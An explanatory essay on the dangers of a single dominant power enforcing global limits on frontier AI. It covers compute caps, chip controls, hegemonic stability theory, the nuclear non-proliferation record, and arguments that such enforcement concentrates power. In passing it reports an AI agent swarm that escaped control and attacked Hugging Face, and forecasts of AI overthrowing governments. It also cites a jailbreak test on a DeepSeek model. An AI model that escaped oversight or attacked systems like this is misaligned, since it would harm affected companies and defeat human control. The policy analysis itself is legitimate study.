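# Dangers of a single dominant power enforcing global limits on frontier AI

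## What global limits on frontier AI are and what enforcing them would take

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the training runs that produce them. Global limits on frontier AI are rules that would bind every state to cap, pause or ban some of its development. Enforcing them would require someone to detect violations by states or companies and stop them. Some supporters expect one dominant state, usually the United States, to do this. Critics worry that this state would exempt itself, use its enforcement powers to protect its own lead, and end up with the unchecked power that the limits were supposed to prevent.

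### Why some people want worldwide limits

One worry is that people will lose control of AI systems. An automated training process, rather than a programmer, sets the hundreds of billions of numerical weights that determine a modern system's behaviour, and nobody can tell from those weights how it will act in a new situation. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, draft a treaty to address this problem in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They think superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, could disempower or kill everyone if its goals diverged from human ones. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, once AI outperforms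 humans at all tasks. Governments have begun to voice a milder form of this concern. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, a state body that tests AI models, told the prime minister in November 2026 that capabilities could outrun the ability to oversee them. The institute called itself highly uncertain.

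The second reason is misuse, such as cyberattacks and bioterrorism. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, a leading AI company, names both in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He also holds that the danger depends on the safeguards developers choose, which is a reason to regulate developers but does not by itself justify a cap on training. The case for stopping dangerous models before they exist is that, once trained, they are easy to copy and run. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a single cluster of a few chips can run it afterwards. The weights are computer files, and no state can prove to another that it has deleted every copy.

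Some people fear that one actor will gain overwhelming power through AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this expectation the dominance doctrine. Its adherents expect AI systems to take over AI research, which speeds up progress and widens a small lead faster than rivals can close it. The leader then develops weapons, such as cyberattacks that disable an opponent's means of retaliation or defences that stop its missiles, and gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to prevail over all rivals and keep doing so. Each of these steps is a forecast, and the paper also describes a replacement doctrine, whose adherents expect AI to take over much human work without upsetting the military balance. The fear of domination matters most in deciding who should enforce limits, because a single strong enforcer might well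 reduce the risks of misuse and of losing control of AI, but bring about that domination through the same strength.

The limits would have to be worldwide because if one state stopped alone, another would take the lead. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An agreement between the United States and China with no enforcement elsewhere might last a couple of years.

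### The forms limits can take

The most concrete proposals cap compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems, most of it in specialised chips. Compute is counted in FLOP, and one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, states would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and would train under supervision, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. This is a severe cap. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. People could keep using these models, but nobody could train another at that scale. Scher and colleagues set the cap low because nobody knows how large a run must be to produce a dangerous model. A threshold can also trigger extra scrutiny instead of a ban. Belfield's *Domestic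 frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) described 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times higher, as the emerging line above which governments wanted such scrutiny.

A cap on compute becomes less effective over time unless states also restrict research. Scher and colleagues estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10^22 FLOP would match a present-day run of 10^24 in a little over four years. Barnett cites estimates of up to sixtyfold a year, which would reduce that time to about one year. One proposal would therefore ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable, while still allowing work on narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Likely only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned work, so inspectors could in principle interview them,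 but ideas are much easier to hide than a building full of chips.

A pause stops frontier training for a period or until some condition holds. Scher and colleagues would wait until a research field has a years-long record of solving the problem of control, which they accept may take decades. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" (quoted in Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he proposes a narrower limit, a national law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help to build its successor.

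Under licensing, only approved projects may train frontier models. Belfield imagines regulators approving each large training run beforehand, as they do for rocket launches, and eventually a public-private partnership between the United States and its allies taking over all frontier training. Belfield thinks such a project would be more legitimate and less open to misuse than one run by a technology giant or a single state. Under this arrangement, the same group of governments would also be both the leading licensee and the leading enforcer.

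Limits can also apply to what a system can do. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes OpenAI's suggestion of thresholds that developers may cross only after showing adequate safeguards. One proposed measure is how well a model predicts text. Such thresholds track the danger more closely than compute does, but they are harder for a foreign enforcer to police, because inspectors can count chips in a data center but need access to the model to test it.

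### Enforcement as a ladder

In *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, Fauchet (2026) asks whether companies, governments or an independent body would monitor compliance. The answer depends on the monitoring and enforcement measures involved, which range from steps that need the inspected state's consent to steps that override it.

The lowest level of enforcement is declaring and inspecting chips. The draft by Scher and colleagues would bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. States would report the chips on their territory and track new ones from the factory, and inspectors would check whether chips were training new models or running old ones. An enforcer needs skilled inspectors, instruments that a hostile government cannot fool, and influence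 over the firms that make the chips. Barnett thinks the instruments still have to advance beyond prototypes. Influence over the firms is more realistic, at least for a handful of states. Belfield finds only one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each nuclear-related item that exporting states control. A government can order one of these companies to keep a register of sales if it is on that government's soil, but other governments have to ask. Inspectors also need the host state's cooperation, and Barnett expects trouble over military data centres, although the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive monitoring of nuclear sites under the START treaties.

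A state that means to cheat will not declare its chips, so enforcement would also need intelligence. Scher and colleagues would combine supply-chain records, power consumption, whistleblowers and the work of national spy agencies. Smuggled chips are especially hard to find because they leave no formal records. Only a few states have satellites, intercepted communications and agents worldwide, and these are expensive and slow to build up. Other states would have to rely on the enforcer's account of what it had found.

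The next step after detection is denying countries access to advanced chips. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which a country could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its domestic rules. Scher and colleagues would also block exports of chipmaking machinery, mainly to states outside the agreement. Denying access requires control of a chokepoint, which could be chip design, fabrication, memory, or the lithography machines that print circuits. It doesn't affect chips that a country already owns, and it becomes less effective as a country learns to make its own.

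Sanctions and visa bans can hurt even a state that no longer needs foreign chips. They work best when the state imposing them has a market or financial system that others cannot easily do without, and can absorb its own losses when trade stops. Small and medium-sized economies can join sanctions, but they can seldom make them effective.

The proposals are vague about measures stronger than sanctions. Scher and colleagues write only that states could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the development of superintelligence. Sabotage would presumably mean a cyberattack on a data centre or covert damage to its power supply. It would require precise knowledge of the target and units able to get inside it, which again only a few states have. Barnett is more explicit, writing that military force might be necessary in extreme cases, as in the most extreme efforts to stop nuclear proliferation.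 That would require long-range forces and the ability to withstand retaliation, and no government can count on withstanding retaliation from a nuclear-armed state. Barnett acknowledges that leaders might be reluctant to use force, but argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably also follow through on enforcement. This argument doesn't apply to an enforcer that has not restrained its own development.

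How forceful enforcement must be depends on how much time the enforcer has. Scher and colleagues leave existing chips in use to keep the benefits of present AI, but they acknowledge that a country openly defying the agreement might then be able to move quickly, leaving others little time to stop it. If states had dismantled the chips and the factories, the same country might need a decade or more. Sanctions are slow, so if a country could finish a system soon after breaking the agreement, sabotage and strikes may be the only measures fast enough. A more permissive regime therefore relies more on force.

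### Who could be the enforcer

A state able to take every enforcement step by itself would be a dominant power, or hegemon, meaning a state so much stronger than the others that it can impose rules on them and withstand the consequences. The United States is the usual candidate, since most AI chips are in its data centres and it already controls exports of advanced chips. But even the United States fits the definition poorly against China, which has nuclear weapons and a large AI industry. China is the other conceivable enforcer. It could not easily deny chips to others, since it is currently a target of American chip controls, but Amadori and colleagues note that believers in the dominance doctrine take it seriously as a contender. A Chinese enforcer has to face the same tests as an American one. Anyone alarmed by the idea of China inspecting the world's data centres while it trains its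 own models has to explain what would make the same arrangement acceptable under the United States. No third state comes close. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) treats the support of both powers as necessary for the global guardrails Britain hopes for.

People use the phrase "AI dominance" for three different situations. In the first, a state leads in AI because its companies have the best models and the most compute. President Trump claimed this position in November 2026 when he called the United States "the world leader in superintelligence", as quoted in Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). A lead does not restrict anyone else. In the second, a state restricts others' access by refusing to sell them chips or models. A state can do this without leading in AI. For example, a country that hosts a maker of lithography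 machines can withhold them even if it has never trained a frontier model. The target can still train whatever it can with the chips it has, and the restriction does not apply to the restricting state's own laboratories. In the third, a state enforces limits on development and stops forbidden training runs wherever they happen.

The United States is in the first two situations and rejects the third. In the same speech Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026), even though his government has opened a dialogue with China on AI risks. Experience with export controls is therefore only indirect evidence about enforced limits. A government that tolerates losing imports may still refuse to let foreign inspectors into its data centres. A leader could also become an enforcer without any treaty. Amadori and colleagues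 describe how a state with a decisive strategic advantage could stop all other AI programmes by threat or attack.

Power concentration is the passing of control over major decisions to very few people or states. It can happen between states, when one country decides what the others may build, or inside a state, when a small group such as a government, a security service or a company's management decides for everyone else. Scher and colleagues warn about the second level, saying that on the present course perhaps one to ten individuals would control superintelligence. They also concede that a government could abuse parts of their own remedy, which includes central data centres and the tracking of researchers. Either level of concentration can occur without the other. A state might dominate others abroad while courts and elections still check its leaders at home, and a weak state might use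 AI controls to gain more power over its own citizens.

### Positions and open questions

No global limits on frontier AI are in force as of December 2026. Companies have made voluntary promises, and Britain hopes that the G20 group of large economies will sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

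Those who argue over how such limits should work, or whether they should exist, take four main positions:

- One dominant power should enforce the limits, because nobody else can do it in time.
- Enforcement by one power produces the very concentration of power that the limits were meant to prevent. This is the self-defeat argument.
- Several powers should share enforcement, with the United States and China at the centre.
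- There should be no global limits of any kind, whoever enforces them.

Having a single dominant power enforce limits on frontier AI raises seven questions. Would the enforcer exempt itself, in law or in practice? Would enforcement make its lead in AI permanent? Would other states accept its right to command? Would they arm and ally against it? Would enforcement make war more likely, because a rival that expects to fall permanently behind may prefer to fight early? How much power would policing AI give to a few people inside the enforcing state? Could any rule bind an enforcer that nobody else is strong enough to punish?

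## The case for enforcement by one dominant power

Hardly anyone argues outright that the United States should police the world's AI development on its own. Different people hold different parts of the case. Some want one country or alliance to lead in AI and set the rules from that position. Others want every dangerous project in the world stopped and care less about who does it. Combined, these views make a case for enforcement by one dominant power, though few of the people who hold them would endorse it.

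### Who holds which part

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, came closest to holding this whole position. In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he wanted the United States to use its lead in AI to "enforce safety norms on the rest of the world". In his plan, American laboratories first protect their secrets so that China cannot steal them, and the democracies build a lead of about two years. That lead lets them slow down at dangerous moments, for instance by delaying for six months to check that their systems are safe. Once it is clear that the United States will win, it offers its rivals a deal. They accept a regime against the spread of dangerous AI, and in return it leaves their internal affairs alone and shares the peaceful benefits of the technology. He expects them to agree because they will know they have lost.

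Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, also from 2024, proposed that an "entente" of democracies secure the chip supply chain, deny chips to adversaries, use AI to gain military superiority, and offer AI's benefits to countries that joined. He hoped for a lasting advantage, which he called an "eternal 1991," referring to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Amadori and colleagues quote this phrase.

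Aschenbrenner has since gone into investing. In his November 2026 letter to investors, as described in Hindustan Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's letter is wacky—and important*, he treats restrictions on AI as a drag on revenue: Anthropic, one of his fund's largest bets, might earn at a rate of $1.2 trillion a year by the end of 2027, or $420 billion under "heavy" restrictions. Amodei still supports a coalition. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he proposes that its members share chips with each other, withhold them from adversaries and admit any country that meets the coalition's standards, with each nation "retaining full authority over its own affairs". In September he added that democratic governments should try to coordinate with authoritarian ones on the pace of AI, on the condition, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*,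 that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake. His coalition would be as strong as a dominant power, but it would not enforce global limits on AI.

Proposals to stop dangerous projects everywhere differ on who would enforce them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that if some technology made it easy for small groups to destroy civilisation, only far stronger policing and global governance could prevent it, but he names no state to provide them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in *Time* in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike, but he wanted an international agreement that also bound the United States. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, told Liron Shapira in *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate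 Pause* that the United States should prepare its enforcement tools now, because they expect it to need them for a deal between the American and Chinese leaders after a disaster.

President Trump wants the lead without the policing. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, quotes him as holding that "whoever wins AI wins".

### Why a large state would pay when small ones would not

The argument starts from the idea that limits on frontier AI are a public good, meaning that everyone benefits whether or not they contributed, and one person's benefit doesn't reduce another's. If nobody builds an AI that escapes human control, Fiji is as safe as France, even if Fiji contributed nothing. Every state would therefore prefer to rely on the contributions of others.

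Suppose that limits are worth 100 to the world and cost 20 to enforce. These numbers are invented because nobody has measured either quantity. One of twenty states receives 30% of the benefit because it has the most to lose. If it enforces the limits alone, it gains 30 and pays 20, so it acts. The other nineteen share the remaining 70, about 3.7 each. Any one of them would lose about 16.3 by enforcing the limits alone, so none does. When the first state acts, the world gets a net gain of 80 that it would otherwise forgo, and the other states get their 3.7 each without paying. A state will act alone whenever its share of the benefit is larger than the cost divided by the total value, which here is 20%.

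Raising the cost to 35 would stop even the large state from acting. The example also leaves out countries that lose from the limits, such as those that expect to win the race or catch up. They will resist, which raises the cost of enforcement.

### Hegemonic stability theory

International economists have long made the same argument, known as hegemonic stability theory. In *The World in Depression*, the economic historian Charles Kindleberger (1973) attributed the depth and length of the 1930s slump to the lack of a country both able and willing to stabilise the world economy. He thought one country had to do this by keeping its market open to goods that nobody else would buy, lending abroad when trade shrank and supplying cash in a panic. Britain had done so before 1914 but was no longer able to, while the United States was able but unwilling, and raised its tariffs in 1930. The theory therefore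 grew out of a case in which the strongest state declined the role, much as the American government now declines it for AI.

Robert Gilpin, a political scientist, was less inclined to see the leading state as a benefactor. His *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) describes dominant states that build an international order because they profit from it. The order then gets more expensive to maintain, while technology spreads to rivals and helps them grow. Eventually the leader can't pay for its commitments, and historically a great war has usually decided which state replaces it. On this account, a state enforcing AI limits would in time lose its position. Aschenbrenner expects otherwise because he thinks a lead in AI helps the leader extend it. If he is right, the decline of past dominant states is a poor guide to what would happen to this one.

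In *The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory* (1985), Duncan Snidal points out that many of the benefits the theory treats as public goods are not, since a country can refuse to trade with outsiders. This objection mostly doesn't apply to limits on AI, because an enforcer cannot protect itself from a runaway system without protecting other countries too. His other two objections apply more strongly.

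One problem is that a state strong enough to provide the good is also strong enough to charge for it. In the example, the large state might demand a payment of 1 from each of the others, which would leave them 2.7 better off than with no limits. It might equally demand 5, which would leave each of them 1.3 worse off, and they would have to pay anyway. The nineteen benefit only if the large state shows restraint, and the theory does not explain why it would.

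Snidal also objects that a small group of states can take the place of a single dominant one. Suppose the large state's share of the benefit falls to 18 and a second state's share rises to 18. Neither will now pay 20 alone, and the theory predicts that the limits collapse. But if the two split the cost, each pays 10 and has a net gain of 8. Cooperation can even improve as a hegemon declines, because states that used to get the benefit free have to contribute. Only a few countries train frontier AI, so the group might need only two members. The public goods argument therefore supports enforcement by strong states, but a case for a single enforcer also has to explain why those states could not agree.

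### Vetoes and speed

One reason to rely on a single power is that individual countries can block collective enforcement. The United Nations Security Council is the obvious body to enforce a worldwide rule, but the United States and China can each veto its actions, as can Russia, Britain and France. American officials tried to avoid this problem in 1946 with the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, which would have removed the veto over punishments, but the Soviet Union would not accept it. Legislatures can block agreements too. Jeremie Harris calls an AI treaty a "non-starter" because the United States Senate would have to ratify it, which takes a two-thirds vote.

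However, this argument overlooks that the veto stops enforcement based on false evidence or pursued for private advantage, as well as enforcement against cheats. Removing the veto is an improvement only if the remaining enforcer judges well.

The other reason is speed. Ireland began pressing the United Nations for a ban on the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. Limits on AI may be needed in far less than twelve years. In 2026, a swarm of AI agents got out of hand at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei thinks that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. Paul Christiano, who heads the non-profit Alignment Research Center, told Patel (2026), in the podcast episode *Paul Christiano*, that without a slowdown there is a one-in-three chance that within a year AI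 will be able to overthrow the government.

If these forecasts are even roughly right, negotiators cannot write a treaty in time. But a lone enforcer would be short of time too. The Harris brothers say that nobody yet has the technology to verify confidently that China has stopped, and an American government acting alone would need it as much as a council would. Christiano himself recommends that AI companies pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and secrets from theft. A government can start with the companies on its own soil, without any power over other countries.

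### Whether any state is strong enough

The conclusion that one strong state must act assumes that there is one. Measured by compute, the United States appears to be such a state. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, puts its share of the world's AI computing-cluster performance in May 2025 at about 75%, against 15% for China. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an analysis finding that Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, will produce only 4% as much computing power in 2026 as Nvidia, its American rival. The American lead in models is much smaller, at "several months" or more by Anthropic's account. Segal calls the AI world bipolar despite the gap in compute. Anthropic thinks tighter chip controls could extend the lead to 12 to 24 months, but it competes with the Chinese laboratories that such controls would hold back.

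A few months' lead in AI would not let any state give orders to a nuclear-armed China. But adherents of the dominance doctrine expect the first state to build superintelligence to become strong enough to overpower all the others. According to Amadori and colleagues, some of them would rather use that position to press other states diplomatically into a non-proliferation regime than attack them. They think their side must try to stay ahead, though few are confident that it will succeed.

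Aschenbrenner expects superintelligent systems to find nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, disable them with tiny drones, and design defences that stop any remaining missiles. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with a 20-to-30-year technological lead destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could matter as much, because AI would produce a century of military progress in less than a decade.

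The comparison leaves out a step. In 1991 the coalition had already built its aircraft, sensors and guided bombs and trained people to use them, whereas a lead in AI models is a lead in software, which somebody has to turn into weapons in the field before the rival catches up or reacts. Aschenbrenner answers that robot factories will build quickly, and that hacking might disable an opponent's forces even before then. Nobody has shown either at the necessary scale.

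The doctrine also fits badly with the fear of losing control of AI. According to Amadori and colleagues, one of its central beliefs is that whoever builds superintelligence will be able to control it. That belief weakens the case for global limits, at least as protection against runaway systems, and anyone who doubts it should not want the enforcer to build a superintelligence to enforce those limits. Aschenbrenner tries to reconcile the two positions by having the leader use part of its lead to make the system safe, which works only if the problem can be solved within a year or two.

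### How the United States held back nuclear weapons

Aschenbrenner takes his historical evidence from efforts to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States offered other countries help with peaceful nuclear technology in return for promises not to build weapons, and it backed the bargain with military power. He calls this the only path "that's been shown to work".

In *Strategies of Inhibition* (2015), the historian Francis Gavin argues that since 1945 the United States has worked to stop or slow the spread of nuclear weapons to friends and enemies alike, and that this was a central aim of its strategy, comparable to containing the Soviet Union. It used treaties, sanctions, export controls, arms sales and promises of protection, and at times it considered attacking nuclear facilities. The promises mattered a great deal because an ally that trusted American protection had less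 reason to want its own bomb.

South Korea and Taiwan show the method at its most effective. Both depended on the United States for their defence and started secret nuclear weapons work. In the mid-1970s American officials told South Korea that the whole security relationship was at stake, and it gave up a plan to buy a French plant that could have produced plutonium. In 1988, after a Taiwanese scientist who had been informing the CIA defected, the United States made Taiwan shut down the reactor at the centre of its programme. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but nine have them today.

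American pressure doesn't fully explain that number, since many countries never wanted a bomb, and South Africa built a few and dismantled them itself. Washington had too little influence over the Soviet Union and China to stop them from building weapons. Pakistan built the bomb partly because the United States needed its help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan in the 1980s and kept sending aid while the programme advanced. The most important success, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, was the joint work of the United States and the Soviet Union, which both wanted to keep the bomb from West Germany and others.

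The nuclear record suggests that a dominant power can hold back countries that rely on it, so it could probably stop an ally's frontier AI programme. But China, whose programme matters most, does not rely on American protection, and the record contains no example of Washington stopping a rival of that size.

### Whether a democracy would restrain itself

Supporters of American leadership acknowledge that the enforcer would be very powerful, but argue that elections, courts and a free press would restrain the United States in a way they could not restrain the Chinese Communist Party. Aschenbrenner bases this argument on humility rather than national virtue. He says he does not know what the right values are, so he trusts a system that can correct its mistakes. He also admits that anyone with such power will find it hard not to use it, and that he can only hope the American system will resist.

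Amodei is one of the people most committed to leadership by democracies, but he is more doubtful and thinks the restraints it depends on are only partly in place. In his view, existing legal protections are not fully equipped for powerful AI, because an army of drones might obey an unlawful order that human soldiers would refuse. He wants courts and legislatures to oversee autonomous weapons, possibly with judges controlling an off switch, and he wants their domestic use banned.

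The institutions were also designed mainly to protect the country's own people. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches did not cover American agents searching a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico. A foreign company could expect little more protection from that ban if an American enforcer wanted to inspect its data centre. The institutions do correct errors in foreign policy, but slowly. The CIA plotted to kill foreign leaders from about 1960, a Senate committee exposed the plots in 1975, and President Ford banned political assassination the following year. An enforcer acting within months would have finished its work long before a similar correction arrived. The argument therefore supports only the comparative claim that an American enforcer would face more restraint than a Chinese one.

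### The alternative of an unrestrained race

Supporters can accept most of these objections and still argue that the realistic alternative is worse. If no one enforces limits, they expect rival states to race towards superintelligence with no time to be careful. Aschenbrenner thinks that a two-year lead leaves a good deal of margin for safety, while a two-month lead leaves none. Anthropic argues that close competition pushes companies to release models before testing them properly and makes governments reluctant to regulate. It adds that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In a test by an American government centre, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

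These figures are a reason to worry about a race that China wins or ties. They are weaker evidence about how carefully a leader behaves when it is comfortably ahead. An American company's agents attacked Hugging Face while the United States was ahead, and Amodei responded by calling on the leading companies to slow down together. A lead makes caution easier, but the leader still has to choose it, and no outsider can require it.

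The choice between one enforcer and an unrestrained race also leaves out a bargain between the two strongest states. Aschenbrenner dismisses a treaty as "fanciful". He argues that Cold War arms control held because each side kept thousands of warheads, so cheating could not bring victory. With AI, he argues, a few months of secret work might bring it, and the temptation would be too strong. His objection to treaties and his hope for American dominance both depend on a small lead being decisive. If it is not, a state gains less by cheating and a treaty is easier to keep, but the United States also loses the means to impose limits on China by itself.

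## The case that enforcement by one power defeats its own purpose

If a small lead in AI is decisive, as Aschenbrenner thinks, an enforcer that stopped building frontier AI could fall behind the first state that cheated. That gives it a strong reason to go on building what it forbids to everyone else. The self-defeat argument starts from this problem and has four premises:

1. Stopping every other state from building frontier AI takes great superiority over all of them.
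2. Once AI decides which states are powerful, that superiority requires frontier AI, so the enforcer keeps what it forbids.
3. With its rivals stopped, the enforcer's lead grows.
4. Nobody outside the enforcing state can then check it, and only a few people inside can.

If all four hold, the limits produce the power concentration that their supporters wanted to prevent.

A government that mainly fears losing control of AI might accept a very powerful enforcer in exchange for safety. But the second premise is a problem for this government too, because an enforcer that keeps training frontier systems can lose control of one. Enforcement would reduce the number of places where such an accident could happen without eliminating the risk.

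### Why an enforcer might keep what it forbids

How much superiority a power needs to enforce limits depends on the target and the method. Withholding chipmaking equipment requires little superiority, whereas stopping a nuclear-armed state from using the chips it already has might require force. So the first premise is convincing for China and much less so for a small country that imports all its chips.

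The enforcer might not need better AI to keep its superiority. If every state's systems stayed at today's level, satellites, spies, aircraft and sanctions would still matter, and the United States is already ahead in most of these. But a state could secretly train a model well beyond the cap and use it, say, to break into the enforcer's military networks. An enforcer that had obeyed its own cap would have to respond with weaker systems. Whether this risk justifies exempting the enforcer from the cap depends on how quickly it can find the violation and how much damage that state can do before then.

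Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, favours a treaty regulating the most advanced AI hardware, but he expects armed forces to demand an exemption whether or not they need one. He regards "military-adjacent actors" as the main source of danger and thinks they will push hard to escape such a treaty. If they succeeded, only armed forces would be advancing AI, and he thinks that might be more dangerous than having no treaty. He made this argument in a reply to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years. Kokotajlo (2025), who led the work on the scenario, reposted the reply with his own comments in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*.

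### How a lead becomes control

The third premise depends heavily on the second. Suppose that AI capability doubles every six months in two states, and that one is a year ahead. The leader is then four times as capable as its rival, and remains so as long as both keep up the same pace. If the leader freezes its rival's development and continues its own, its advantage grows to 64 times in two years. If it freezes both, its advantage remains fourfold, so enforcement widens the gap only if the enforcer exempts itself.

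A lead can also widen without any enforcement if progress keeps accelerating, as it might once AI does most AI research. If each state's capability is inversely proportional to the time left before it would become infinite, and the leader is 24 months from that point while its rival is 30 months away, the leader begins 25% ahead and is seven times as capable after 23 months. Enforcement would only speed this up. These numbers are invented, and no real process accelerates forever. Theft could also narrow the gap.

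In *AGI and World Government* (2026), a short note from the research organisation Forethought, William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar explain how a technical lead might turn into political control. They start with the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. If its developers can make the system follow instructions reliably, someone has to decide what those instructions are. The obvious arrangement gives the project's governing board the final decision whenever the instructions are unclear or need changing. The board then controls the system and any successors the system builds.

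If AI research then speeds up enough, the project gains a decisive strategic advantage, as in the dominance doctrine, unless others intervene quickly. MacAskill and Hadshar think it might then automate more than 99% of the economy, raise its own army, disarm other states without bloodshed and stop rival projects by sabotage, persuasion or force. The board could still give power away, for instance by publishing the model, but that would be its own choice. The project would in practice be a world government, even if nobody had meant to create one.

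Whether an AI project could end up ruling the world depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid improvement lasts, and how far the project can manage without outsiders. Other states might intervene first by threatening war, or refusing to supply parts for making chips, until the project gave them its model. A company is less likely than a government to end up ruling the world, because its own government can watch it and take it over.

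MacAskill and Hadshar would therefore prefer a project run by several democratic governments under a temporary agreement. They illustrate the benefit by supposing that any one democratic leader has a 20% chance of trying to make the project autocratic. If four leaders had to agree, the chance would fall to 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.16%. This calculation assumes that the four decide independently, which is doubtful if the same political movement comes to power in several allied countries. It also assumes that each can block the others. If the United States held the chips and the model weights, its partners might have little power to stop it.

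Buterin worries about what happens inside a state. He argued in 2023 that even despotic empires left people some freedom, because rulers could not watch everyone and had to work through local officials. AI could watch everyone, and like Amodei, he worried about robot soldiers. He feared that a political elite of 500 people, or even a board of five, might control a country and never lose power. According to ForkLog's *Buterin Proposes 'Adversarial Interoperability' Strategy to Combat Monopolies*, he has since described the state, corporations and uncontrolled civil society as three forces whose progress people value but whose excessive strength they fear.

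### The same argument about a race

The most thorough version of the self-defeat argument is about racing to build superintelligence. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended an American programme to build AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Katzke and Futerman replied a month later in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the assumptions behind such a race are also reasons not to run it.

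They assume, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence gives the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about their survival. For the advantage to be decisive, military capability must jump suddenly, because rivals could match or interrupt a gradual rise. The AI must also be able to overcome nuclear deterrence, or a nuclear-armed state could still threaten retaliation.

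On these assumptions, a state would have to get past three dangers to win:

- **War.** A rival about to lose its nuclear deterrent has reason to attack data centres and chip factories before the project succeeds. The racing state is safe only if rivals don't grasp what superintelligence would do, if it can hide the project, or if rivals expect to win. But rivals who don't understand its importance are no reason to race, and a project that size would be very hard to hide. If rivals expect to win, the race is so close that no time remains for safety.
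- **Loss of control.** A system that can defeat armies is a catastrophe if it escapes, and a sudden jump in capability leaves little time to work out how to control it. Competition also draws researchers and money away from that work.
- **Power concentration.** Whoever controls the system, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, gains the same advantage over other Americans as over foreign armies. Katzke and Futerman think this would make a successful coup far more likely. Because the project would be rushed and secret, the public would have no say in it.

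They take no position on whether superintelligence would be decisive, so their argument works best against people who say it would be, such as Aschenbrenner. It has little force against someone who wants American leadership in AI for trade or ordinary military strength.

They propose mutual restraint instead and illustrate it with a game. If the United States and China both hold back, each gets 10. If both race, each gets 1. If one races alone, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Racing is better only if the other side is also racing, which makes this a trust dilemma. Let *p* be the probability that the other side holds back. Holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better if *p* is above one in nine. Verification would not have to be perfect to give each side that much confidence.

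Katzke and Futerman also expect inspection to be easier than in most arms control. Inspectors usually need so much access that they might learn military secrets, but a superintelligence project would need huge, distinctive data centres, which a state could keep separate from its military AI. Katzke and Futerman think enforcement would rarely be needed, because the fear of war "may be enforcement enough".

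The result depends on racing alone being worth only 2. Those numbers are illustrative, and a government that trusted itself to control superintelligence and remain a democracy might value winning alone at 20. That government would do better by racing, whatever the other side did. A rival that trusted the agreement might still hold back, so the agreement would need someone able to enforce it.

### From races to enforced limits

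Neither Katzke and Futerman nor MacAskill and Hadshar write about a state that enforces limits. Katzke and Futerman's account of mutual restraint also contradicts the first premise, since states that hold back willingly do not need a superior power to stop them. Turning either work into an argument against a dominant enforcer therefore requires extra steps.

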